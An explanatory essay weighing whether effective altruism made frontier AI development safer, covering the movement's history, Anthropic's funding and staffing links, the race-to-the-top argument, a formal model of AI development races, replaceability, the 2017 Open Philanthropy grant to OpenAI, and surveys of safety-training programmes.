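# The case that effective altruism made frontier AI development safer

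## Effective altruism, frontier AI and the claim to be judged

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that began in Oxford around 2009 and uses evidence and reasoning to work out how to do the most good with money and careers. Its members have funded malaria nets and campaigns against keeping hens in cages. For about a decade, some of them have also worked on the dangers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Many took jobs at the companies that build those models, while others paid for research, helped write company safety rules or pressed for laws. Defenders of the movement say this work has made frontier AI safer. Some critics reply that the same people helped speed up AI, and others say much of the safety work is for show.

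### How part of the movement came to put AI first

The movement's usual starting point is a 1972 argument by the philosopher Peter Singer. He argued that anyone who passes a child drowning in a shallow pond should wade in, even if it ruins a good suit, and that distance makes no moral difference, so people in rich countries should give up luxuries to save lives abroad. In 2007 Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld set up GiveWell to find out which charities do the most with a donation. Two years later the Oxford philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill launched Giving What We Can, whose members pledge at least 10% of their income. It started with 23 signers and now has almost 11,500, according to Infobae's *Estudiantes prometieron en 2009 donar el 10% de sueldo* (2026). The movement got its name in December 2011, when seventeen people voted for it while founding the Centre for Effective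 Altruism, according to MacAskill's *The Definition of Effective Altruism*.

Effective altruism has no membership roll. The Centre for Effective Altruism's *What is effective altruism?* describes the community only as people who care about helping others and use evidence and reason to work out how. "Member" therefore has to mean someone who identifies with the movement, and reasonable people will disagree about borderline cases, which include some heads of AI companies.

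Effective altruists look for problems that are large, tractable and neglected. At first that mostly meant global poverty. AI met the same criteria if one accepted that a machine more capable than people might escape their control, that the damage would fall on every later generation as well as this one, and that hardly anybody was working to prevent it. The technical side of the problem is alignment, which means making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend. Even now, according to *Effective altruism in depth*, the introductory essay on the movement's main website, only a few thousand researchers work on alignment, compared with hundreds of thousands or more who make AI systems more powerful.

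Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) won many members over to concern about AI risk. The EA Forum's *History of effective altruism* gives figures for the shift. In the first survey of the movement, in 2014, 71% of respondents supported work on global poverty, and 54% supported at least one of the far future, AI risk or existential risk (threats to humanity's survival or long-term prospects). Respondents could pick several causes. By 2019, 22% said that they had moved to the long-term group from another cause since joining. In 2022 that group received 34.3% of EA funding, though AI was only one of the risks it covered.

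Karnofsky's change of mind mattered more than most because he also led the movement's main grantmaker, then called the Open Philanthropy Project. Karnofsky (2016), in *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*, wrote that when he encountered the worry about AI in 2007, he assumed that the relevant experts had strong reasons to ignore it. As he got to know AI researchers, he came to think that no field had the relevant expertise. This shows only that the question was open and that few people had looked, which is weaker than expert agreement that the danger is real. Karnofsky added that the attention AI risk had received by then was "significantly (though not exclusively)" due to people in EA. He had a stake in this claim, but he was fairly candid and also wrote that he was not certain he had been right to change his mind.

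Early effective altruists often favoured "earning to give", taking a well-paid job and donating much of the salary. From around 2015 the central organisations played this down, partly because billionaire donors had arrived and the movement was now shorter of skilled people than of money. AI safety needed technical staff in particular. *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) reports that members went to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind because they believed in AI's potential both to help humanity and to cause great harm.

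The rationalist movement, which outsiders often confuse with EA, is an online community that formed around the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky and the blogs Overcoming Bias and LessWrong. Its central interest is clear thinking rather than charity. The two movements overlap heavily in people and ideas, AFP reports, and both give very high priority to preventing human extinction. But Yudkowsky was warning about superintelligent AI in the 2000s, before EA had a name, so some of what people credit to EA, or blame on it, may be due to the rationalists.

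### The organisations

Eight bodies come up repeatedly in the argument.

- Coefficient Giving, which went by the name Open Philanthropy until November 2025, is the largest EA-linked funder of AI safety. It grew out of a partnership between GiveWell and the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna.
- 80,000 Hours, which MacAskill and Ben Todd started in 2011, advises people on careers that do good. The name is a rough count of the hours in a working life.
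- METR is a non-profit that measures what AI models can do unaided. It also helped to devise responsible scaling policies, the published rules by which a company ties stronger safeguards, or a halt, to dangerous abilities found in its models.
- Redwood Research is a non-profit that studies, among other things, how to keep an AI system from doing damage even if it is working against its developers.
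- MATS is a training programme that pairs newcomers to alignment research with established mentors.
- OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, began in 2015 as a non-profit meant to guard against dangerous AI, and took a grant from Open Philanthropy in 2017.
- Anthropic, the maker of Claude, is the company that seven former OpenAI employees founded in 2021. Its shares began trading in November 2026.
- Google DeepMind is Google's AI laboratory and the maker of Gemini.

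### Three degrees of link, and the case of Anthropic

An organisation can be called "EA-linked" because it has money from EA donors, has staff who belong to the movement, or merely shares ideas with EA. Money usually leaves a record, and membership leaves a partial one in pledges and conference lists. Shared ideas are the weakest ground for giving EA credit, because two people can reach the same worry about AI separately or get it from the same book. People easily lose these distinctions in public argument, especially now that the Trump administration uses attacks on EA to discredit wider anxiety about AI.

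Anthropic has all three links, and each needs some qualification.

Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and then EA's most famous donor, directed a $500 million investment in Anthropic, and Moskovitz was another early investor, according to CNN's *Why Anthropic is obsessed with existential risk* (2026). FTX collapsed in 2022, and a court later sentenced Bankman-Fried to 25 years in prison for fraud. The bankrupt exchange's stake in Anthropic sold for $884 million, Fortune (2025) reported, and the money went towards repaying FTX's customers. Both investors were buying shares in a company that builds frontier models, not making charitable grants for safety research, so critics of acceleration can cite the same money as evidence for their side.

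It is harder to settle who counts as a member of EA. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, says he is not part of it. In 2023 he called himself "sympathetic" to its ideas but opposed to sorting people into tribes. Yet he signed the Giving What We Can pledge in 2010, within a few months of its launch, and as a graduate student he wrote publicly about a $10,000 donation made with GiveWell's help. His sister Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, has also said she doesn't identify with the term. Her husband, Karnofsky, joined Anthropic's safety team in 2025.

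The early signature is good evidence that Dario Amodei was part of the movement's first circle, but it shows little about where his views on AI came from. As Infobae notes, people who signed in 2010 promised to fight poverty in developing countries, and Giving What We Can widened the wording to improving the lives of others only in 2014.

The *Financial Times* counted more than 60 current and former Anthropic employees among the pledge's signers, according to Gizmodo's *The Effective Altruists Reportedly Have Their Mojo Back Thanks to AI*. The *Wall Street Journal* put the number at 50 or more. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic now employs over 5,000 people, so even if all 60 still worked there, they would make up little more than 1% of the staff. That percentage probably understates the movement's influence, because most of the earliest employees came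 from the AI safety community and many from EA, according to Nolan, and early hires shape a company more than later ones. Counting signers is also an imprecise way to measure that influence, since many members never sign and a signer may care only about malaria.

Anthropic seems to stand much closer to the effective altruism movement than its competitors do. Early in 2026 nearly 30 Anthropic employees registered for an EA conference in San Francisco, more than twice the number from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta's superintelligence laboratory combined, according to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?*. Three of the Anthropic employees were recruiters, who may have gone to hire. Transformer discloses that Coefficient Giving is its main funder.

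The shared ideas are clearest in Anthropic's account of its own purpose, though someone could hold them without having heard of EA. Anthropic argues that if AI might cause a catastrophe, careful people should be among those who build it. Its theory of a "race to the top" is that a safety-minded company at the frontier leads its rivals to adopt better practices.

Anthropic is therefore EA-linked, but it is not an EA organisation. Its record can count for or against the movement only in proportion to what EA money and people contributed to it.

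### The claim and its two rivals

A manifesto from Stanford's EA group, quoted by Gizmodo, says that the movement turned AI safety from a marginal academic topic into a priority for researchers at all the big AI companies. Making safety a priority does not necessarily reduce risk, and the claim at issue is the stronger one that frontier AI carries less risk today than it would if EA had never taken an interest in it. Defenders base this claim on six alleged benefits.

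1. Safety teams. According to *Effective altruism in depth*, people from the movement helped to start alignment teams at DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic.
2. Alignment research. EA donors paid for work on alignment, and on interpretability (working out from a model's internal activity what it represents and why it acts as it does), at a time when few others would. Members also helped the computer scientist Stuart Russell to found a research centre at Berkeley.
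3. Company policies, above all the responsible scaling policies.
4. Laws and institutes. EA-linked groups advised legislators and helped to staff government bodies that test AI models.
5. Insider accountability. Employees who take catastrophic risk seriously should be readier to object, resign or go public when a company cuts corners.
6. Public concern. *Superintelligence* became a bestseller, and a wave of books, reporting and documentaries on AI risk followed.

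These categories overlap, so adding them up might count one good hire three times. For example, a safety team drafts the company's policy, and public concern helps a law to pass.

The first rival claim is that acceleration outweighs the benefits. A critic can accept all six items and still think the world is worse off, because the same people and money also produced better models, a new frontier company and more competition. Anthropic's founders have never hidden their view that leading on safety requires building advanced models, which Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn't destroy humanity* reported in 2023. Amodei argues that refusing to build would deprive people of AI's benefits or leave the technology to authoritarian states, while building too fast would be reckless. NDTV's opinion column *Anthropic's Seven Billionaires Create A New Kind Of AI Hazard* objects that this reasoning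 has no stopping point, since there is always some less cautious competitor to stay ahead of. Some of the harshest critics come from the safety community. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told Nolan that many researchers he knows consider Anthropic the company most likely to get everyone killed. Adler was relaying other people's views and gave no numbers, but his remark shows that people worried about AI risk don't necessarily support Anthropic.

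The other rival claim is that the benefits are mostly safety-washing, meaning work or promises presented as safety that mainly serve reputation, recruitment or capability. Albergotti (2025), in *Anthropic launches new effort to study AI's economic impact*, noted that critics accuse the company of using safety and regulation to consolidate power and raise its valuation. CNN counted more than 250 uses of the word "safety" in Anthropic's share prospectus. A sincere company would write such a document, but so would one that had found safety to be a good selling point. Even a sincere company could be safety-washing, because the definition depends on what the work mainly serves, and people can be honestly mistaken about that.

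The two criticisms are in tension. Blaming EA for speeding up AI assumes that the movement made a large difference to what happened, while calling the safety work window-dressing implies that EA made little difference to safety. Both can be right if EA sped up capabilities without improving safety, but each needs its own evidence.

### Four questions for every piece of evidence

A benefit must have occurred, been due to effective altruism, been unlikely to happen otherwise, and lowered risk to support the claim that the movement made frontier AI development safer. The alignment teams illustrate which of these conditions is hard to establish.

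It is easy to check whether the teams existed, but whether EA was responsible for them depends on who founded and funded them, and on whether those people belonged to the movement at the time or had only read the same authors. A further question is the counterfactual effect, the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the person, grant or company in question. A business that sells a chatbot needs it to follow instructions, so commercial pressure alone might have produced some kind of alignment team, perhaps later or smaller. EA's contribution would then be the extra years of work or the extra people. The movement's preference for neglected problems strengthens its case, because early work in an empty field is less likely to duplicate what others would have done, though this advantage shrinks as more people enter the field.

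The question of what would have happened anyway applies to harms as well as benefits. A defender who excuses Anthropic's part in the race because rivals would have built the same models must also consider whether those rivals would have hired safety researchers. Critics who discount Anthropic's safety work on the same grounds must likewise consider whether the race would have happened without it.

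The hardest thing to establish is whether any of this lowered risk. A method that makes a model more obedient also makes it easier to sell, and a company may use the extra confidence to release stronger models sooner. Nobody can observe a catastrophe that didn't occur, so researchers must rely on proxies such as a model's behaviour in tests, a release that a company delayed at some cost, or a law with penalties. People who agree on all the facts still disagree about how well those proxies measure the danger.

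## Theory: can joining a race make it safer?

Part of the dispute is about whether people who fear a technology should help to build it. This question can be argued without evidence about what any company did, and some of the main arguments predate Anthropic.

### The case for taking part

The case begins with the claim that powerful AI is coming no matter who builds it. If that is right, careful people who stay out don't prevent it, and they leave frontier development to people who worry less about the risks. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) bases the claim on scaling laws, the finding that AI models improve predictably as developers train them with more computing power. The essay adds that members of Anthropic's founding team worked out those laws and led the training of GPT-3. Their work therefore contributed to the race that the essay treats as inevitable.

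Defenders expect a place at the frontier to bring better safety research, influence over industry norms and a hearing from governments.

Anthropic gives four reasons why its safety research needs the largest models. The most serious problems may appear only in systems close to human ability. Some safety methods, such as having a model judge its own answers against written principles (Constitutional AI), work only on large models. Researchers also need to see how well their methods work as models grow. Finally, if large models turn out to be very dangerous, convincing evidence of the danger will come only from studying them.

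These are good reasons for safety researchers to have access to frontier models, but they don't by themselves justify founding a company to build such models. A government institute can study a model that someone else trained, if the developer allows it. Anthropic also argues that somebody has to get the latest safety research into real systems quickly, and that this takes an organisation with the right experience. That seems plausible, but such an organisation has to fund itself, which puts it under the same commercial pressure as its rivals. Anthropic admits that safety-motivated research could speed up the release of dangerous technology. It says it trained the first Claude in spring 2022 and kept it for safety research until the best public models had nearly caught up.

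The value of being at the frontier also depends on how hard alignment is, and Anthropic says it doesn't know. In its optimistic scenario, existing methods such as RLHF (training a model on people's judgments of its outputs) are already nearly enough, so a safety-minded company adds little. Anthropic's research matters most in the intermediate scenario, where alignment is hard but solvable. In the pessimistic scenario, nobody can make very powerful AI safe, and the company's job is to prove this and warn the world. Anthropic cautions that a pessimistic world might look like an optimistic one until very powerful systems exist.

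Some critics think we are already in something like the pessimistic world. *Isn't it important to race ahead so we can do alignment research?*, a page on the website for Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, calls the current approach a dead end for alignment, however well it works for capabilities. On this view, aligned superintelligence might be possible with different tools, but years of research on today's models won't produce those tools.

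Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who left Open Philanthropy for Anthropic, makes the broader case for taking part and is unusually candid about its weak points. *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith, 2025) lists things that a frontier company is well placed to do, such as setting good standards for testing, sharing credible evidence of danger and supporting the right regulation. Carlsmith thinks Anthropic does more good than harm, though he is less sure than he would like to be, and he is wary of any account in which it does these things at a crippling cost to its business. He also puts the chance that this technology destroys humanity's future in double digits. He thinks the only good justification for trying to build superintelligence now is that someone else may build it anyway, so his case depends almost entirely on the inevitability premise. Carlsmith planned to accept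 Anthropic shares and acknowledged the conflict of interest.

Governments probably listen more to a company that builds the best models than to a campaign group, but the company also has more to lose from the rules under discussion. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (September 2026) observed that the people calling for a slowdown had both the clearest view of AI's progress and the strongest incentives to keep racing. Alex Bores, a New York legislator, pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat state proposals for mandatory outside audits.

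### The race to the top, step by step

Dario Amodei explained Anthropic's theory in an interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast, *Transcript for Dario Amodei*. He contrasted it with a race to the bottom, in which companies cut corners to keep up and "it doesn't matter who wins because we all lose". His alternative has five steps, each of which depends on an assumption.

1. A company adopts a good practice that it could have skipped. This assumes that it can afford the practice and still keep its position in the market, which is why the theory needs a company at or near the frontier.
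2. The practice wins it recruits, customers or a better reputation. This assumes that those people can tell substance from show. Amodei thinks researchers can.
3. Rivals copy it, out of admiration or because nobody wants to look irresponsible. This assumes that looking bad costs them more than the practice does.
4. The copies are real. A rival that copies only the announcement gets the same headlines for less.
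5. The first company loses its advantage and has to invent something new. This assumes that it goes on finding good practices it can afford, and doesn't make up the lost ground with stronger models instead.

Amodei's example was interpretability. He said that Anthropic worked on it for three or four years with no commercial application. When recruits joined for that reason, he said, he told them to explain this to the companies they had turned down, and those companies soon started interpretability teams too. He didn't name the companies, and he isn't a neutral source. Still, the mechanism is believable, partly because interpretability was easy to copy. A small research team doesn't delay a product. But if a company holds back a finished model for six months, a rival that gains customers from the delay has little reason to do the same.

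Another problem is that if one reckless developer is enough to cause a catastrophe, safety depends on the worst company in the field, and good practice at the other four may not help much. Amodei didn't claim that competition was sufficient. He also wanted some targeted regulation, and Fortune reports that he champions regulation alongside the race to the top. Anthropic meant its responsible scaling policy, the first of its kind, as an example for other companies, and the texts of their policies can show whether they followed it.

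Amodei also said that staying at a company and arguing with its leaders is generally unproductive, and that it is better to leave and show them another way of working. He may well be right, but the company then loses the employees who were arguing for caution.

### A model of the race

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute studied the race to the bottom mathematically, eight years before Anthropic was founded.

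In their model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability *c* between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. The larger µ is, the more the race depends on capability and the less a team gains by skimping on safety.

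A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is its "enmity". A team with enmity 0 doesn't mind who wins, while a team with enmity 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The model's solution is its Nash equilibrium, the set of choices from which no team would gain by changing its own choice alone.

The logic is easiest to follow when every team knows the others' capabilities. Suppose the leader is ahead by a gap Δ and chooses safety *s*. To overtake, the second team must cut its own safety to just under *s* − Δ, so winning is worth roughly that much to it. If it lets the leader win, it gets *s*(1 − *e*), where *e* is enmity. The two payoffs are equal when *s* = Δ/*e*, and if the leader were any safer, the second team would do better by overtaking. So the leader chooses safety Δ/*e*, up to a maximum of 1. With a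 lead of 0.3 and enmity of 1, the leader takes a 70% risk of disaster. Halving the enmity cuts the risk to 40%.

If no team knows any team's capability, including its own, a team that cuts its safety by a small amount raises its chance of winning by that amount divided by µ. But it bears the extra risk only if it wins, which has probability 1/*n* when there are *n* teams. Balancing the two gives *s* = µ/(*en*), again up to a maximum of 1. Adding a team doesn't change the gain from cutting safety, but it makes each team less likely to win and bear the extra risk, so safety falls.

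In the remaining case, each team knows only its own capability, and the weak teams gamble. When skill matters a great deal, adding a team can lower the risk rather than raise it, because a weak team becomes less likely to win.

The paper's formulas give the following risks of disaster at enmity 1. Each arrow goes from the risk with two teams to the risk with three.

| Importance of skill (µ) | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all of them |
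|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% → 67% | 67% → 75% | 67% → 75% |
| 2 | 0% → 33% | 33% → 50% | 42% → 53% |
| 6 | 0% → 0% | 3.7% → 3.1% | 16% → 22% |

These are properties of the model and shouldn't be read as estimates of real danger. Risk is lowest when no team knows any team's capabilities, including its own, a result that Armstrong and colleagues found surprising. Knowing that its lead is small gives the leading team a reason to cut corners. This doesn't make secrecy a good policy, because, as the EA Forum's *AI race* points out, secretive teams find it harder to trust each other, and distrust increases hostility. The same page notes that cooperation may become harder when prominent people describe AI as a contest that one side will win outright. Anyone who spread that picture as a warning, including effective altruists, could have made the race a little worse.

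### A third company enters

In the right-hand column of the table, adding a third company to a two-company race always raises the risk. That column is probably the closest to reality, because frontier companies publish test scores and sell access to their models. The new company raises the risk even if it doesn't win, because the expected gap between first and second place shrinks from a third of µ to a quarter, which leaves the leader less room to be careful.

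One good reply from defenders is that the race may already be so dangerous that a newcomer can hardly make it worse. If µ is 0.1 and no team knows its own or its rivals' capabilities, the risk goes from 95% with two teams to 97% with three.

A more hopeful reply is that the newcomer may be more careful than the company it displaces. Armstrong and colleagues gave every team the same enmity, so their results don't cover this case, but their reasoning extends to unequal teams. The leader chooses the highest safety level at which no rival wants to overtake it, which is the smallest value of Δ/*e* among its rivals. Suppose a reckless company with enmity 1 is 0.3 behind. The leader's safety is then 0.3. A careful newcomer arrives only 0.1 behind, with enmity 0.2. It wouldn't try to overtake unless the leader's safety rose above 0.5, so the leader's safety stays at 0.3 and the newcomer does no harm.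 If the newcomer's enmity were 0.5, the leader's safety would drop to 0.2.

In this version, the newcomer improves safety only if it weakens the reckless company as well as passing it, because a company in third place still puts pressure on the leader. If the newcomer hires away enough of the reckless company's researchers to leave it 0.5 behind the leader, the leader's safety rises from 0.3 to 0.5. If the careful newcomer takes the lead itself, it can't slow down much either while a reckless company is close behind.

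The argument therefore depends on enmity, which in this model means how much a company minds another company winning. Amodei told Fridman that in a race to the top it doesn't matter who wins, which would be an enmity close to 0. Yet people often start careful AI companies because they don't trust the others with the technology, and anyone with that distrust minds a great deal who wins. Investors who want a return also tend to raise enmity. But a company that reduced enmity among all the teams, through shared research or joint commitments, could lower the risk by more than its own entry raised it. For example, with µ at 1 and all capabilities known, the risk is 67% for two teams at enmity 1 and 53% for three teams at enmity 0.5.

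The 2013 model also leaves out the mechanism of the race to the top. In the model, precautions only slow a team down, teams don't learn from each other, and there is one finish line and no government. In reality, some safety work makes a product easier to sell, and Amodei's theory probably describes that work better. The model seems more accurate for precautions that slow development without appealing to customers, and those may be the ones that matter most as AI becomes more dangerous.

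### "Someone else would have done it"

Effective altruists call this idea replaceability, and they were applying it to careers long before the argument over Anthropic. MacAskill (2013) used it in *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference* to defend well-paid but controversial jobs. If an altruist turns down a job in finance, somebody else will take it and cause the same harm, and that person is less likely to give the salary away.

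The movement's careers advisers soon grew uneasy about how people were using the argument. 80,000 Hours' *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015) described two mistakes. Some people took harmful jobs and ignored the harm because someone else would have done the work anyway, and others turned down useful jobs for the same reason. Replaceability shows only that a person's impact is smaller than it looks. 80,000 Hours stressed that nobody knows how much smaller, and pointed out that half of a large harm or benefit is still large.

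Kuhn adds in *Replaceability arguments are overblown* that some companies don't have a fixed number of jobs. He gives the example of the trading firm Jane Street, which hires everyone it finds who is good enough, so a new recruit makes the firm bigger instead of taking someone else's place. Frontier AI companies short of good researchers may well work the same way. If so, a safety researcher who joins one adds to its safety work, just as an engineer who joins adds to its work on stronger models.

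In arguments about EA and AI, defenders tend to apply the discount only to the harms and critics only to the benefits. Partisanship probably explains some of this, but each side also has a real argument about which people were hard to replace. Defenders say it was the people working on safety, because thousands of engineers and billions of dollars were going into capabilities while almost nobody worked on safety. That fits the recent past better than the period before ChatGPT, when few people believed in simply making models bigger. Amodei told Fridman that "some single digit number of people have driven forward the whole field" by seeing what larger models could do. He has good reason to overrate that group, since he counts himself among those who saw it early. But if he is even roughly right, "someone else would have done it" is a weak excuse for the capabilities work of those years, though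 rivals might still have made the same advances a little later.

### A worked example with invented numbers

All the numbers in this example are made up. Suppose the risk of an AI catastrophe would be 10% without any EA involvement. Suppose also that the safety work people credit to EA removes 15% of that risk, and that 60% of the work would not have happened otherwise. The counterfactual gain is then 10 × 0.15 × 0.6 = 0.9 percentage points.

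Now suppose the same people made powerful AI arrive sooner, and each lost month of preparation adds 0.1 points of risk. Losing nine months would add 0.9 points and cancel the gain. On net, EA would have lowered the risk by 0.3 points if six months were lost and raised it by 0.3 points if twelve were.

Modest changes in the assumptions can reverse the result. If only 30% of the safety work depended on EA, the gain is 0.45 points, and four and a half months of acceleration would cancel it. If the work removes between 5% and 25% of the risk, which is not a wide range for something nobody has measured, the break-even point is between three and fifteen months. On the pessimistic view of alignment, the safety work removes almost none of the risk, so almost any acceleration is a net loss.

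The example also shows that discounting only one side can change the answer. Suppose EA-linked people appear to have brought powerful AI forward by twelve months, and that 60% of both this speedup and the safety work would not have happened without them. Discounting both sides leaves a gain of 0.9 points and a loss of 0.72, for a net benefit of 0.18. A defender who discounts only the harm gets a net benefit of 0.78 points, while a critic who discounts only the safety work gets a net harm of 0.3, even though they agree on every underlying number. Applying the same discount to both sides makes the net effect smaller but can't change its sign, so replaceability can decide whether EA helped only if one kind of work was harder to replace than the other.

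The weakest part of the calculation may be its assumption that every lost month matters equally. If Anthropic is right that useful safety research needs powerful models, losing a month in 2021 mattered less than losing one just before dangerous systems arrive will. But speeding up early can also attract money and competitors that accelerate later development, so a month's acceleration in 2021 may end up shortening the time to prepare by several months.

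## Grant and career records: who staffed the safety teams

Whether EA's safety work outweighs any acceleration depends partly on how much of that work would have happened without the movement. Grant pages, founders' biographies and surveys of trainees are good evidence of who paid whom and who worked where, but much weaker evidence of what would have happened otherwise. Most of them also come from organisations with a stake in the answer.

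### The 2017 grant to OpenAI

In March 2017 the Open Philanthropy Project recommended a grant of $30 million to OpenAI, or $10 million a year for three years. OpenAI was then a non-profit about fifteen months old that worked mostly on advancing the state of the art in AI. Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy, was to join the board and oversee safety and governance with one other director. According to *OpenAI general support* (2017), Open Philanthropy expected most of the benefit to come from this partnership rather than from the money.

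Open Philanthropy reasoned that a handful of companies would matter enormously if AI transformed society soon. It wanted to be close to any group outside academia and government that was openly working towards such AI, led the research and employed top researchers, and it thought OpenAI and DeepMind fitted best. It believed a group like that could employ safety researchers and make their subject respectable. It also thought that if transformative AI arrived within 20 years, OpenAI would probably have far more influence than organisations that worked only on reducing risk.

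OpenAI had asked about money for safety research, but Open Philanthropy gave it general support, which it could also spend on making its models stronger. Karnofsky planned to visit OpenAI about once a week and to argue for alignment research, analysis of future policy problems and good basic research. After three years, Open Philanthropy would ask whether OpenAI had become a significant force for reducing risk and whether the partnership was helping. It set no measurable target for either question, such as a size for the alignment team.

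People at the two organisations also had close personal ties. Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, both OpenAI researchers, were technical advisers to Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Open Philanthropy disclosed these ties, but it also said that its choice of OpenAI and DeepMind rested largely on its technical advisers' views, so the choice is hard to treat as independent. The grant also deserves less credit because Amodei and Christiano were at OpenAI before the money arrived.

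Writers on the EA Forum have since argued about what the grant changed. In the thread *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat*, a commenter who had reviewed messages from 2016 and talked to Karnofsky thought OpenAI was effectively certain to have started without the grant. Without it, OpenAI would probably have raised money again sooner and created its for-profit company before 2019, or its other funders would have given more.

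Another commenter replied that frontier research depends partly on luck, and compared it to drawing balls from an urn at $1 million a draw, with a 1% chance of a breakthrough each time. On those invented numbers, $30 million gives a laboratory with no other money a 26% chance of at least one breakthrough. But OpenAI's original funders, including Elon Musk, had promised up to $1 billion. If they had paid in full, OpenAI would almost certainly have had its breakthrough without the grant. If they had paid only $100 million, the $30 million grant would have raised the chance from 63% to 73%. So the grant probably had little effect on OpenAI's progress, though it may have had some.

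The effect on safety is even harder to determine. The commenter who had talked to Karnofsky said that he had held space for safety and governance concerns and encouraged the other leaders to spend time on them, but the commenter wasn't sure what could legally be made public. This account is believable, but outsiders can't check it. According to a recollection in the same thread, Sam Altman, OpenAI's co-founder, would not have minded if Open Philanthropy had declined to join. If so, Open Philanthropy might have had some influence without spending $30 million.

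Hoffman (2017), an early critic, argued in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive* that if the money from Open Philanthropy's grant meant little to OpenAI, the benefit to OpenAI must have been the endorsement of a leading safety funder. By his count, the grant was larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined. The endorsement may well have been the grant's largest effect, since it could influence where people worked as well as where money went. Some EA Forum writers accept that the grant encouraged effective altruists to work at OpenAI and think this was good on balance. Others think that speeding up the AI race even slightly would outweigh the benefits.

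A little over two years after its founding, OpenAI listed Karnofsky as a director alongside Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever. Karnofsky left the board in 2021. In November 2023 the board, which still included people with links to effective altruism, dismissed Altman, who returned within days.

### From OpenAI to Anthropic

By then many of the people Open Philanthropy, EA's main funder, had hoped to work with had left OpenAI. In 2021 Dario and Daniela Amodei, the interpretability researcher Chris Olah and four other former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic. Christiano left the same year and started the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit from which METR later grew. OpenAI kept hiring safety researchers and in 2023 announced a new team, Superalignment.

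Some people in that group had clearer EA links than others. Dario Amodei had signed the Giving What We Can pledge, and both he and Christiano had advised Open Philanthropy. For most of Anthropic's other founders, leaving with Amodei is weak evidence that they belonged to the EA movement. They might have agreed with him about safety, trusted him as a manager or wanted to build models their own way.

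Anthropic's first investors had clearer links to effective altruism. In May 2021 the company announced a $124 million round led by Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who had long funded AI risk research. Moskovitz also invested, as did Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google. Tallinn is closer to the rationalists than to EA, so his investment is evidence of EA influence only through shared ideas. Bankman-Fried led a $580 million round in April 2022 and contributed $500 million, about 86% of the total.

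Both rounds came before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, after which Anthropic could raise billions from Google and Amazon. In 2021, few investors would have put that much money into a company with no product and founders who talked about catastrophe. Without these rounds, Anthropic might have raised less, grown more slowly, or never reached the frontier. This is probably the strongest case of EA-linked money making a large counterfactual difference. But that difference was a new frontier company, so critics who argue that EA accelerated AI can cite it too.

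### What the training programmes report

Most safety researchers are not founders, and EA influenced them through advice, student groups and fellowships. Coefficient Giving's team for this kind of work has 11 staff and gave away more than $150 million in 2025. *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, by a member of the team, describes a 2023 survey of 329 people who worked, or seemed likely to work, on global catastrophic risks. They included employees of AI companies, non-profit staff and promising people early in their careers. The survey asked them to name, without prompting, the four most important influences on their careers.

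| Influence | People who named it | Share of 329 |
|---|---|---|
| University groups | 82 | 25% |
| 80,000 Hours | 66 | 20% |
| EA conferences | 38 | 12% |
| Yudkowsky's writing | 37 | 11% |
| MacAskill's writing | 17 | 5% |
| Singer's writing | 14 | 4% |
| Bostrom's writing | 12 | 4% |
| MATS | 6 | 2% |

In all, 60% named at least one programme that Coefficient Giving's team was funding. This is good evidence that EA institutions helped form this group, but the group isn't a random sample of people in AI safety. The funder chose whom to ask, partly to evaluate its own grants, and counted people whose work it considered promising. Someone who came to AI safety through a computer science department without encountering EA would have been less likely to get the questionnaire.

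People who name an influence also aren't necessarily saying they would have done something else without it. 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding* cites the same survey to support its view that the field would have grown much less without active recruitment. But 80,000 Hours is one of the influences in the table and takes money from Coefficient Giving, so its claim isn't independent evidence.

MATS publishes more about its graduates. In a 2025 advertisement for its ninth programme, it said that it had helped more than 450 researchers in three and a half years, and that 80% of those who finished before 2025 were working on AI safety or security. More than 200 were at a group of employers that included Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, AISI, the RAND think tank and several non-profits. The advertisement didn't give the share hired by frontier companies or explain what counted as safety work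 at a company that builds the models. In its advertisement for summer 2026, MATS repeated the 80% figure and said that around 10% had co-founded AI safety start-ups. It gave the number of fellows as 446, slightly below the earlier figure, so the counting is either loose or has changed.

The *MATS Spring 2024 Extension Retrospective* covers 36 scholars who stayed on for further research. Within five months of leaving, 61% were working full-time on AI safety and another 22% were doing some safety-related work. The total of 83% is close to the advertised 80%, so a figure of that size may depend on including part-time work, though the two counts cover different people. A third of the scholars were doing independent research, which usually means living on grants or savings, so a job at a frontier company was not guaranteed.

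A third source is a survey of 123 MATS alumni from the third quarter of 2025. MATS warns that successful and engaged alumni were more likely to answer, so it treats the results as an upper bound on its effect. Asked how MATS had helped, 32 respondents mentioned better research or technical skills, 30 a stronger résumé, 24 professional connections and 21 a reference from a mentor.

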